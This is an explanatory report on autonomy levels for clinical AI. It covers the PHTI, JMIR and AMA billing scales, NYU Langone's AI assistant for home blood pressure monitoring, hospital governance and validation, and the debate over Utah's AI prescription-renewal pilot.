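# How much human supervision AI needs in routine clinical care

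## What it means for clinical AI to be supervised or autonomous

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes part in patient care. Some of it reads scans or summarises charts. Some of it works on routine clinical operations, which are frequent care tasks that follow a written protocol, such as adjusting a blood pressure drug, renewing a prescription or screening for eye disease. In most of these uses, a clinician approves what the AI proposes before anything reaches the patient. People disagree about whether every case still needs that approval, notably specialists in clinical informatics. The term refers to both the field and the hospital staff who fit information systems to clinical work and are responsible for how those systems perform.

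The dispute is about autonomy levels, meaning how far an AI may carry out a given task before a human must authorise it. Several groups have published scales of these levels, but they use "autonomous" for quite different arrangements. Following a single patient through them makes the differences easier to see.

### One patient on the prescribing ladder

Suppose a patient with high blood pressure takes a low dose of one drug and measures their blood pressure at home with a cuff that sends each reading to the clinic. This arrangement, in which a care team acts on readings sent from home, is called remote patient monitoring. For a week the readings have been around 150 over 95, against a target of 130 over 80. The clinic's protocol calls for titration, which means raising or lowering a dose in steps until the patient reaches the target. Someone or something has to notice the readings, choose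 a new dose and put it into effect.

In February 2026, after a closed workshop with leaders from health systems, insurers, developers and federal agencies, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American organisation that evaluates digital health tools, published a scale of AI involvement in this kind of prescribing. The lowest level has no AI. The dose changes only when a nurse or doctor reads the numbers, decides on a new dose and enters it in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' charts and that clinicians use to place orders and prescriptions.

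At Level 1 (assistive AI), the device displays the trend, and the clinician reviews the data, makes the decision and writes the prescription. A badly drawn trend could mislead the clinician, but the software cannot change the dose.

At Level 2, which PHTI labels semi-autonomous, the AI analyses the week of readings before the clinician does. It then either recommends a higher dose or escalates the case, which means handing it to a human because it falls outside set limits or the AI is uncertain. The clinician must approve any change, so the dose stays the same if the clinician refuses or never opens the request.

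At Level 3, supervised autonomy, the AI reads the data, applies an algorithm, and tells the patient to take the new dose. Clinicians approved the algorithm and its safety thresholds weeks or months earlier, without this patient in front of them. They intervene only if the case crosses a threshold, though they can still stop the dose change if an alarm sounds or they happen to look.

At Level 4, full autonomy, the AI starts and adjusts prescriptions without a clinician's oversight. The patient is then the last person who can stop a bad dose, by declining to take it.

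PHTI places most commercial products at Level 1 or 2. It lists Level 4 as hypothetical, since no product cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, operates without oversight. Level 3 is rare, and the blood pressure pilot that PHTI cites for it is a single-arm trial of lifestyle guidance, which is much less risky than changing drugs. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, is a closer example. It gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. The physician Rajiva Gupta explained in the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that clinicians set UpDoc's targets and limits, and that it can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

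People in the field often describe the same levels by the human's role. At Level 2 a human is in the loop, which means a clinician approves each AI output before it takes effect. At Level 3 a human is on the loop, which means the AI acts within set limits while a human watches, reviews afterwards and can intervene. At Level 4 the human is out of the loop, and no clinician authorises or watches the case. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego, sorted clinical AI into three generations on this basis at a meeting in May 2026. Healthmonix, a health software vendor that reported the talk, counted UC San Diego Health among four organisations whose deployments had moved beyond AI making suggestions for a clinician to act on.

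A human in the loop may still pay little attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, and a clinician who approves forty dose changes in a morning is at risk of it. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) lists automation bias as a risk of AI that only advises. Once the AI carries out tasks itself, the main risk in this framework is that the supervisor can override it but fails to do so.

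### A second scale and its two boundaries

Nine months after the prescribing ladder, *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), divided the same range differently, into five levels. At A0 the AI only supplies information, and at A1 it also gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action that a human must confirm. At A3 it acts on delegated authority within set bounds. Liu and Liu call the top level, A4, "adaptive autonomous management".

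For the patient with the high readings, an A0 tool might show the trend or fetch the guideline. An A1 tool would add advice, such as that the dose looks too low. At A2 the AI writes the order, including the drug and dose, but the order needs a signature. At A3 the AI orders the new dose itself, within limits. An A4 system would presumably manage the patient's blood pressure over months and revise its plan as readings came in.

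Liu and Liu assign a system's level according to who has the authority to execute the action and whether a human authorises it for the particular case. They also record how strongly the AI's output influences the decision, how far its actions reach in time and how freely its scope can change, but they use these only to describe the system after assigning its level.

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries. One, the action-enablement boundary, lies between A1 and A2, where the AI begins to prepare orders that a computer can execute. Below this boundary, a clinician who agrees with the advice still has to write the prescription, which gives them a chance to think about the patient's kidneys and other drugs. Above it, the clinician can approve the order with one click, so Liu and Liu want explicit, informed authorisation for each case before the order goes out.

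The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. An AI past this boundary may act on a patient's case without a human authorising that case. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, draws the same line between drafting an order set for approval and placing the order. The kind of failure to expect also changes at the boundary. When a clinician misreads a recommendation, the mistake still passes through at least one person. Failures in systems that act are faster and harder to trace, and can spread before anyone notices, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders. Some of the inbox tools it describes already send replies to patients in certain configurations.

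Both scales put the main divide between the level where a clinician approves each change (Level 2, A2) and the level where the AI makes changes within limits (Level 3, A3). They differ lower down because the prescribing scale has a single level for everything a clinician must approve, from a sentence of advice to a finished order. At the top, PHTI defines Level 4 by the absence of oversight, whereas A4 is named for the AI's freedom to adapt, and a clinician could still watch an adaptive system closely.

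They also disagree about whether greater autonomy should be the goal. PHTI holds that realising the full value of AI requires progress towards Levels 3 and 4. Liu and Liu call greater autonomy optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. They pair the scale with safeguards, such as a written record of what the AI may do and under which conditions, and acknowledge that their worked examples do not establish that delegated action is safe. Independent evaluators have yet to establish whether different reviewers would assign the same tool to the same level.

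### The billing classes

American doctors encounter a third set of terms when they bill. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set they use to report services to insurers. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI services by the software's output, regardless of the underlying technology, and does not define "AI". The CPT panel revised the classes in May 2026 because applicants and reviewers could not tell where the boundaries were, especially between the lower two. By then, the panel had accepted 43 codes under the scheme, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

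Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without deriving a new measure from it, and a physician or other qualified professional has to interpret the result. Augmentative software derives something qualitatively different from its input, such as a risk score. Adding and averaging do not count, so software that only averages our patient's weekly readings would not be augmentative, while software that calculates a validated stroke-risk score partly from them could be. Autonomous software produces a clinically meaningful interpretation without a professional being involved at the time.

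The autonomous class has three levels of its own:

- At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must use judgment to accept or reject it.
- At Level II the software allows a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action, for example through an alert.
- Level III software starts the action automatically and continues unless a professional intervenes, with physicians reviewing how it performs over many interventions.

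A tool that recommends a specific dose and waits for the doctor is "semi-autonomous" on the prescribing ladder and, on a natural reading, "autonomous" for billing. A vendor could honestly use either word. Level II is hard to place. If the new dose goes out because nobody pressed cancel, no human has authorised that particular dose, so the arrangement is past the delegation boundary even though a doctor could have objected. The table compares the scales using the blood pressure case, but the matches are approximate because the schemes classify by different criteria.

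| What happens to the week of readings | Prescribing ladder | JMIR scale | Billing class | Human's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads the raw numbers | No AI | None | None | Does the whole task |
| AI displays the trend | Level 1 | A0 | Assistive | Does the whole task, with help |
| AI advises a higher dose | Level 2 | A1 | Autonomous, Level I | In the loop |
| AI writes the order, clinician signs | Level 2 | A2 | Autonomous, Level I | In the loop |
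| AI changes the dose unless a clinician cancels | Level 3 | A3 | Autonomous, Level II | On the loop |
| AI changes the dose within limits, clinicians monitor | Level 3 | A3 | Autonomous, Level III | On the loop |
| AI starts and adjusts drugs with no oversight | Level 4 | A4 at the nearest | None | Out of the loop |

The last row has no billing class because even Level III calls for physician oversight.

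### Where the ladders come from

Scales like these come from human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, where Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up an influential ten-level scale of automation. Later work divided the single scale into stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), because a designer can automate one stage heavily and leave another to people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stressed that automation changes what people do as well as taking work off them. The best-known descendant of these scales is SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels for cars. As ANSI, the American standards institute, points out, the human does at least part of the driving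 up to Level 2, and from Level 3 the system does all of it while engaged. SAE assigns roles by the system's design, regardless of how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control runs still has the role of driver, much as a doctor who signs something without reading it has still approved it.

### What an AI can do and what it may do

An AI system's capability, meaning what it is technically able to do, is separate from what an institution permits it to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. It defines levels of autonomy by the user's role, rising from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, so a very capable system ranks low if it must consult its user before each step. Gupta reported in the Hindustan Times that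 MIRA, an AI system that researchers tested on 311 simulated patient records, reached 87.8% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 78.1% for physicians. That result is evidence of MIRA's capability, but it does not give MIRA permission to diagnose patients.

In hospitals, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) may know which dose to choose and still need a senior doctor's agreement. Participants in the PHTI workshop suggested that AI, like residents, could gain independence as it demonstrates competence.

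Competence may not be enough to justify autonomy, though. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil first assess what a system can do and treat that as the upper limit on its autonomy. They then choose the permitted level by considering impact, reversibility and accountability. A strong system can therefore be closely supervised, while a weaker one gets more freedom within a narrow scope. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) reach a similar position on machines that act physically on patients. They hold that competence is necessary but that the recoverability of failures limits how much authority to grant, meaning whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and contain its consequences.

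Those tests carry over fairly well to a drug dose. If a dose of blood pressure medication is one step too high, the next readings will often show it, and the patient can go back to the old dose. But if the patient has already stood up, fainted and broken a hip, going back won't undo the injury. According to Kallur's summary in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA's October 2026 framework also separates what an AI is allowed to do from what the evidence shows it can do.

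### Fixed rules and language-model agents

"AI" covers at least two very different ways of choosing the patient's new dose. One is a fixed rule-based algorithm, which might raise the dose one step if the weekly average exceeds a set value, no reading is too low, and the last kidney test was normal. The same inputs always give the same answer, and a committee can read every rule before the first patient enrols.

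An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with software tools, instead of only producing text or a score. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Given the same week of readings, an agent could search the chart, find a note about dizziness, message the patient to ask about it and draft an order based on the reply. Dinc distinguishes medical agents from rule-based decision support by their planning, action, reflection and memory. This flexibility lets an agent use information that no rule covers, but it also prevents anyone from listing the agent's possible actions in advance. PHTI's participants noted that it is hard to explain why a generative model gave a particular response.

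A system's technology does not determine how autonomous it is. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, so it has few powers but high autonomy. The same is true of a fixed dosing rule that instructs patients directly, while a sophisticated agent that may only write drafts has many powers but low autonomy. A product can also combine the two technologies, with a language model holding the conversation and a fixed rule setting the dose. Evidence that a rule adjusts drugs safely is therefore of little use in judging an agent that chooses the dose itself.

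People use these terms loosely. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), a qualitative study of agentic AI in health care, treats the contested meaning of "agentic" as a problem for accountability. Full independence is still a projection. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 300 studies, mostly of agents for medical imaging, and judged that no current system fully ran a clinical workflow from end to end with humans stepping in only for exceptions.

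### Levels belong to tasks

A blood pressure programme may send reminders on its own, wait for a signature before changing any dose and pass alarming readings straight to a nurse, so calling the whole product "Level 2" would misdescribe the reminders. Liu and Liu therefore classify each task together with its action, in the workflow where a hospital uses it. SAE similarly assigns a car's level to the feature that is engaged. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which covers robots in clinical care, warns that a single label can hide differences in what a machine senses, what it recommends, how far the work proceeds and who remains accountable.

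The level of supervision can vary between patients for the same task. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes that an AI act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and support a clinician on the rest. In blood pressure treatment, for example, the AI could adjust the dose on its own for a patient taking one drug, but need a doctor to approve the change for a patient with kidney disease.

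How much autonomy AI has in prescribing depends on the task. PHTI reports that Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions for 190 common drugs without human involvement. It also calls fully autonomous blood pressure prescribing hypothetical. These statements are consistent because renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen is a different task from starting one or changing its dose.

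### Why a higher level is not a better one

An autonomy level describes who authorises an action, not whether the dose was right or the patient's blood pressure came down. Shujaat notes, for example, that the same high level of autonomy has different implications for planning the stages of a removable tooth aligner than for cutting bone, because the dentist can revise the aligner.

The case for giving AI more autonomy has to rest on results, and it may be a good one. Only about one in four Americans with high blood pressure has it under control, and the PHTI participants wanted to compare AI with the care patients receive now, which for some is none. Many health systems are still uncomfortable with Levels 3 and 4, partly because of instinct and unsettled liability, and partly because they reasonably question whether a tool that worked elsewhere will work for them. Local validation, which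 means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients and workflow before and after it goes live, can answer that question, though one workshop participant thought that requiring it everywhere would deny care to those who need it most. A hospital with good local results and nurses free to answer escalations might sensibly run a dosing tool at Level 3, while a hospital with nobody to answer them at weekends would do better to keep the same tool at Level 2.

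## How a health system runs an AI assistant in a care programme

NYU Langone Health, a large academic health system in New York and Florida, began monitoring patients at home in 2017. Its blood pressure programme now supports about 4,500 patients a month and collected more than 100,000 readings in 2024. Rodriguez, Andreadis and colleagues, who built an AI assistant for the programme, report these figures in *Integrating Generative AI into Remote Patient Monitoring* (2026).

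### The work that people do

*Developing and Scaling Remote Patient Monitoring Capacity in Ambulatory Practice* (Singh, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how NYU runs its home monitoring. A doctor or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, orders monitoring through the electronic health record. The order specifies how often the patient should take a reading, which readings trigger an immediate alert and which staff receive them. The patient connects a cuff to a phone app, and the readings go into the chart.

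Nurses usually monitor the readings, though some practices use pharmacists. They review readings outside the thresholds as they arrive and the rest once a week. They also message each patient at least weekly and phone at least monthly. When a reading might call for a different drug or dose, they escalate the case to a doctor or advanced practice provider, who makes any change.

In NYU's cardiology practice, a nurse practitioner checks the readings every week and calls patients to adjust their drugs. Zhang, Millet and colleagues estimated in *Program Cost and Return on Investment of a Remote Patient Monitoring Program* (2025) that the cardiology programme cost $330 per patient, including $172 for the nurse practitioner's time reviewing data. The estimate covers only 100 patients, but it shows why NYU would want software to shorten that review.

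NYU also had trouble getting readings from patients. Between July 2022 and June 2023, fewer than half of the patients with any kind of monitoring order ever sent a reading. Connecting a device took about 70 clicks across three apps until the team cut it to 10 for certain cuffs. Staff could not easily tell which patients were not sending data, because the EHR inbox listed only those who were. The team replaced it with a report on the whole group of patients. In January 2023, more than four in five patients enrolled in the programme had sent nothing for at least three months.

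Home monitoring still helped many of those who took part. NYU Langone gave devices to nearly 1,000 patients with uncontrolled blood pressure at its Family Health Centers, which serve poorer neighbourhoods, and found that they were more likely than patients in usual care to bring it under control. Clinicians adjusted these patients' drugs, so the result supports home monitoring but not the AI that NYU added later.

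### What the AI Brain does

NYU calls its assistant the AI Brain. It is generative AI (software that produces new text) connected to the EHR, and it has two parts. A chatbot encourages patients to keep sending readings and helps with device problems. A second agent, for clinicians, summarises each patient's trends, writes text for the chart and drafts messages to patients.

Suppose the patient with readings around 150 over 95 stops sending them. The chatbot might ask the patient whether the cuff has disconnected. Once the readings resume, the nurse could open the chart to a short summary and a draft message instead of a column of numbers. The nurse would still decide whether to involve the doctor, who would still choose the dose.

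Researchers, software engineers, designers and physicians developed the system together. They set up advisory committees of patients and clinicians, held workshops to learn how the programme worked in practice, and consulted the committees at each stage.

The team then evaluated whether the AI Brain could work inside the existing programme, whether people found its content acceptable and useful, and whether it was secure, with favourable results on all three. There is less evidence about its effects on care. Rodriguez and colleagues report only early observations that the chatbot could reduce missed readings and that the summaries made data easier to review. They leave long-term clinical outcomes, patients' trust and performance at larger scale to further study. Nobody yet knows whether patients whose care team uses the AI Brain end up with lower blood pressure. The developers also evaluated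 their own product, so an independent trial would carry more weight.

Engaging patients, summarising and drafting are different from prescribing. In MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop*, Devin Mann, NYU's director of digital health innovation and one of the AI Brain's developers, said that a human still titrates doses and predicted that this would end within five years.

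The summaries are at A0 on Liu and Liu's scale because they only supply information. A draft message that a nurse must approve is at A2. The chatbot presumably answers patients without anyone approving each reply, which gives it more freedom than the drafting tool, though in much less risky matters. Choosing the dose would be a new task for the AI, which NYU would have to test separately.

### Who is responsible for what

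A large health system usually has a senior clinician in charge of how clinical software works in practice. At NYU this is Paul Testa, the chief health informatics officer. Elsewhere the title is often chief medical informatics officer or chief medical information officer.

Michael Han holds the last of these titles at MultiCare Health System in Washington state. Han compared three products that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note, enrolling about 550 clinicians. *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the team measured time spent in the chart, after-hours work, productivity and billing codes, and that the share of clinicians with at least one symptom of burnout fell from 60% to 16%. Those are good reasons to buy such a product, but they do not show that the notes were accurate. Han's next priority was a single display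 for monitoring all of MultiCare's AI tools for bias, safety, declining performance and financial return.

Some health systems have created a separate post of chief health AI officer, held by Karandeep Singh at UC San Diego, to oversee AI across the organisation. A medical informatics chief has to oversee AI alongside order screens, alerts and everything else in the electronic health record.

Nurses handle most of the readings in a programme like NYU's, and nursing informatics leads fit tools to their work. At Advocate Health, based in North Carolina, these leads helped build a conversational AI that contacted 15,000 patients who had missed follow-up appointments after a hospital stay for high blood pressure. According to AONL's *Advocate Health uses AI-outreach tool for patients missing follow-up appointments*, the AI explained how to take and report a reading, and patients who could not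 report one reached a nurse. The design depends on having nurses available to take those calls.

Below the leaders, informatics clinicians turn a protocol into rules and screens, and analysts connect the data and track performance. At NYU, the EHR's data structure made it difficult to match incoming readings with the orders for them, so the health system had to reassign staff to do it.

A governance committee decides which tools the system may use and on what terms. These committees are fairly new in many places. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, from Becker's Hospital Review, cites a survey of 233 health systems in which nearly 70% of chief financial officers reported some kind of AI governance structure in 2025, up from 40% a year earlier. That could include structures that exist on paper but have little control over what a department buys.

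Front-line nurses and pharmacists are often the first to notice when a tool goes wrong. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, advises hospitals to teach them when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. It also recommends giving them a clear way to report worrying outputs.

### Who can change a tool's permissions

The doctor who orders the monitoring has some control over it. At NYU, that doctor sets each patient's alert thresholds and can end the monitoring. The institution decides whether to change what an AI may do for every patient.

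*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests tying the required approval to the type of action. An agent could read a chart without approval, but a clinician would have to sign off each message it drafts. Placing an order or changing the medication list would need explicit approval every time. The guide offers these tiers as a starting point for hospitals to adjust.

A hospital can enforce such limits through the EHR's access settings, which can let an agent read certain kinds of record for certain patients and block it from writing anything. These settings are a stronger safeguard than an instruction to the AI, because a summarising agent with no access to the order system cannot change a dose even if it misreads the chart.

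The guide also asks hospitals to decide before launch who may pause a tool and who may restart it. They should decide which conditions will pause it automatically and how staff will work while it is paused. The clinical and informatics teams should choose those conditions themselves instead of leaving them to the vendor, and they should rehearse a shutdown. A rehearsal may show that the backup plan needs a nurse whom nobody has scheduled for nights or weekends.

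The guide leaves each hospital to decide who holds these powers. Withdrawing a permission should be much easier than granting one. The informatics clinician on call should be able to pause a dosing tool on a Sunday without calling a meeting. The governance committee should decide whether to move the same tool from Level 2 to Level 3, using evidence from the hospital's own patients. Pausing a tool gets harder as a programme grows. If NYU's summaries failed, nurses could go back to reading the numbers, but a programme that had used AI to enrol three times as many patients might not have enough nurses to do so.

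### From request to retirement

Suppose a clinic wants to go further than NYU has and use a tool that recommends dose changes for a clinician to approve. The clinic would first submit a request describing the problem and why the tool might help. Health systems have learned to be selective at this stage. Houston Methodist once ran about 25 AI pilots at the same time and has since concentrated on fewer suppliers and proven uses. AHRQ advises hospitals to ask a vendor for its clinical validation data, the known ways the product fails and any patient groups for whom it is less accurate.

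In the risk review, the committee works out how the tool could hurt someone. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends specifying the target patients, the expected benefit, the failures the hospital would not accept and the conditions under which staff should not use the system. The list applies equally to blood pressure, where one unacceptable failure might be recommending a higher dose for a patient who has reported fainting.

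The next step is local validation, in which analysts could run the tool on past readings from the hospital's own patients, and clinicians could compare its recommendations with the protocol and with what happened to those patients. The gastroenterology review calls for this even when a regulator has cleared the product, if the hospital's patients, equipment or workflow differ materially from those in development. A dosing tool might perform well overall but badly for patients with kidney disease, so the hospital needs to include enough of those patients in the test to find out.

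Health systems do a silent run because live data are messier than old data. The tool receives readings as they arrive, but the staff treating patients do not see its output. Analysts can then check whether readings arrive on time and whether the tool has the latest laboratory results. An agent that last synchronised with the chart several hours ago could recommend a dose for a patient whose condition has since changed. A silent run cannot show how clinicians will respond to the recommendations, because they do not see them.

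A cautious launch begins with one clinic. NYU piloted its simpler device connection this way before extending it across the health system. During the pilot, the hospital finds out whether people use the tool as intended, including whether they read a recommendation before accepting it.

Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use. AHRQ wants hospitals to add AI categories to their incident reports and to compare the tool's actual performance with what the vendor promised. Overall accuracy can stay the same while performance deteriorates at one site or with one model of device, so the gastroenterology review recommends that hospitals also track results by subgroup. It also recommends that they test each software update, document its approval and keep a way to go back to the old version. A later section covers the statistics of how many cases staff need to check by hand.

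A hospital that tracks only the minutes an AI tool saves might keep a tool that it ought to change or withdraw. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging, and found that workload, efficiency, adoption, safety and later outcomes did not consistently improve together. A tool whose output was good on average could still make serious errors and need a lot of checking.

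Health systems also retire tools for reasons unrelated to safety. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reported that technology leaders were dropping products that patients ignored or that Epic, the leading EHR vendor, had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall cameras at Renown. A virtual navigator may give good answers and still not be worth its licence fee if few people use it.

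### Guidance and certification

Hospitals can draw on published guidance for these steps. The Joint Commission, an independent body that accredits American hospitals, has worked with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) since June 2025. ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* reported that they published guidance that September on AI policies, local validation, monitoring and use. CHAI published more detailed governance playbooks in June 2026. A week later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

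The certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. The law firm Hooper Lundy points out that it does not certify individual AI products or decide which uses are appropriate. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. Patients there can take the certificate as evidence that the organisation has a process for checking its AI, but not that a particular dosing tool has passed.

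### How many hospitals test their AI

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports the newest national figures on testing, from 2024. Among hospitals that used machine learning in their EHR that year, 70.7% reported checking all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 62.6% in 2023, and 56.9% reported checking all or most for bias, up from 45%. Only 58.1% evaluated or monitored all or most models after launch, although 16 of the 19 governance frameworks in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* stressed maintenance and monitoring.

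Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and "checking" could mean anything from a careful local study to a look at the vendor's results. The remaining hospitals may also have tested some of their models.

A larger problem is that the AI hospitals use has changed since 2024. The 2024 figures cover machine learning models in the EHR, many of which predict things such as whether a patient will deteriorate. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. For generative AI integrated with the EHR, the figure was 61%, up from 32% in an earlier study of 2024. They did not report how many hospitals tested these newer tools, and the 2024 testing rates are a poor guide to how carefully hospitals check a chatbot or a drafting agent like NYU's.

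### Where health systems stood in 2026

By 2025, 81% of American hospitals used some form of AI. The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations, at 73%. Fewer hospitals used AI for the functions of NYU's assistant, with 42% generating messages for patients and 32% offering a patient-facing chatbot. NYU is also unusual in having built its own assistant, since only 29% of the hospitals with generative AI had developed any of it themselves. Hospitals in larger systems were more likely to have done so. A small independent hospital will more often depend on a vendor's design process and have fewer people to check the result.

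By February 2026, AI agents, which act on their own, were already doing routine office work on a large scale. That month the chief information and digital officer of Intermountain Health, a Utah-based system of 33 hospitals, told Becker's Hospital Review that one agent had sorted more than 150,000 reports of computer problems in five months, saving an estimated 20,000 staff hours. Another had resolved about 35,000 questions from employees, roughly the work of 40 full-time staff. Agents in the call centre confirmed, rescheduled and cancelled appointments. These figures are the organisation's own estimates.

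Clinical use was much further behind. Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and its digital chief said governance, security and monitoring had to come first. Northwestern Medicine, in Chicago, reported early success with agents in administration, documentation support and coding, where it could tolerate some errors, but its vice president of information services said high-stakes clinical use was still in the "first inning". HonorHealth, in Arizona, had gone a little further, using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery. Its chief transformation officer reported that patients accepted them surprisingly well and that staff could care for more people. HonorHealth had not yet extended the agents to other departments.

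In October, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still ruled out some uses of AI altogether.

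## The case for a clinician approving every clinical action

Some doctors, nurses and health system leaders would let AI read charts, recommend doses and even write orders, provided that a clinician approves every clinical action before it takes effect, however routine it looks. Their main argument is that nobody knows a decision is routine until someone competent has looked at the case.

### The dispute over renewals in Utah

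In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal in the first phase, and the state plans to relax that check in stages if the results are good.

In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories supported exploring AI in medicine, but had learned of this pilot only after it was running. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) dates the request to March, but that was when board members questioned the head of the state's AI office at a meeting.

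The board wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". Whoever renews a prescription has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. The board warned that without this reassessment, patients could spend months or years on outdated treatment.

Suppose the patient with high blood pressure has reached the target and asks for more of the same drug six months later. This request looks routine but may be unsafe if the patient has started taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with some blood pressure drugs, harm the kidneys. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become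 dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and that in all phases the AI must ask about new side effects, check interactions and allergies, and escalate complicated cases. Both sides accept that a renewal includes a reassessment, but they disagree about whether software can do it. A chatbot can ask about ibuprofen, and the board members did not explain why software could not carry out the checks they listed. Their case is stronger for problems that nobody anticipated when writing the software's questions.

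### Who else holds this view

John Whyte, chief executive of the AMA, objected to the pilot within days of its launch. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, Nolan (2026) quoted Whyte as saying that patients are at risk whenever someone makes clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight. Whyte welcomed AI for administrative work and decision support, but said that even "so-called routine care" takes judgment, context and the ability to recognise "when something isn't routine at all".

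The AMA's standing policy is a little less strict. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reproduces it alongside a proposal for model laws against substituting AI for a prescribing physician. The policy calls for a qualified human in the loop of medical decisions "with few exceptions", and defines that human as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Read literally, this would exclude the nurse practitioner who adjusts drugs in NYU's cardiology programme and three of the physician assistants who signed the Utah letter. People who support review by a competent human may still disagree about who qualifies.

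Nurses' organisations make a similar claim for their own profession. The American Nurses Association holds that nurses must remain the accountable decision-makers for patient care. National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* goes further and objects to remote monitoring in which a nurse sees a patient's data only if an algorithm flags it. The union, the largest for registered nurses in the US, notes that AI often misses signs such as skin tone or the smell of a patient's breath. This is a good argument for bedside nursing, but it has less force for home blood pressure readings, because a nurse reviewing them remotely cannot observe those signs either.

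Health system leaders often follow the same rule for more practical reasons. Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, said in *Kill switches, guardrails* (Becker's, 2026) that AI there can prepare an order "but a clinician must click 'accept'". He attributed the limit to regulation, liability and culture, not to what the models can do. Lee Schwamm, chief digital health officer at Yale New Haven Health, requires a human in the loop for all clinical decision support but lets administrative tools run with periodic audits once they pass set benchmarks. Kathy Azeez-Narain of Hoag Health System, in California, added the moral reason that the physician is responsible for the outcome of anything that influences a care decision.

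Some of these people treat the rule as provisional. Zane said humans still sign every order "for now". The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, takes AI in health care as a given, but argued in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) for suspending and redesigning the pilot because neither federal nor state checks were protecting patients and flawed data collection might leave the state with little to learn from it. Good enough results could in principle satisfy Aaron and the College, but not National Nurses United, which holds that patient care will always require nurses.

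### Why people who build and use these tools keep them on a short lead

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, researchers at Stanford and two other universities interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025. The participants included developers of healthcare AI, people who integrate it into clinical work, and clinicians who use it. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered what "agentic" means, how independently current systems work, and when the participant would trust or override one. The researchers coded the transcripts using grounded theory, a method that builds explanations from what participants say instead of testing an existing hypothesis.

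Nearly all participants said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One reason was liability, since clinicians answer for what happens to the patient whether or not AI contributed, and so are cautious about trusting it. Participants also worried about errors that are easy to miss, such as a medication record without the dose in milligrams, and about inconsistent answers. When one participant repeatedly asked a system which clinical trials the same patient was eligible for, it sometimes listed four and sometimes none.

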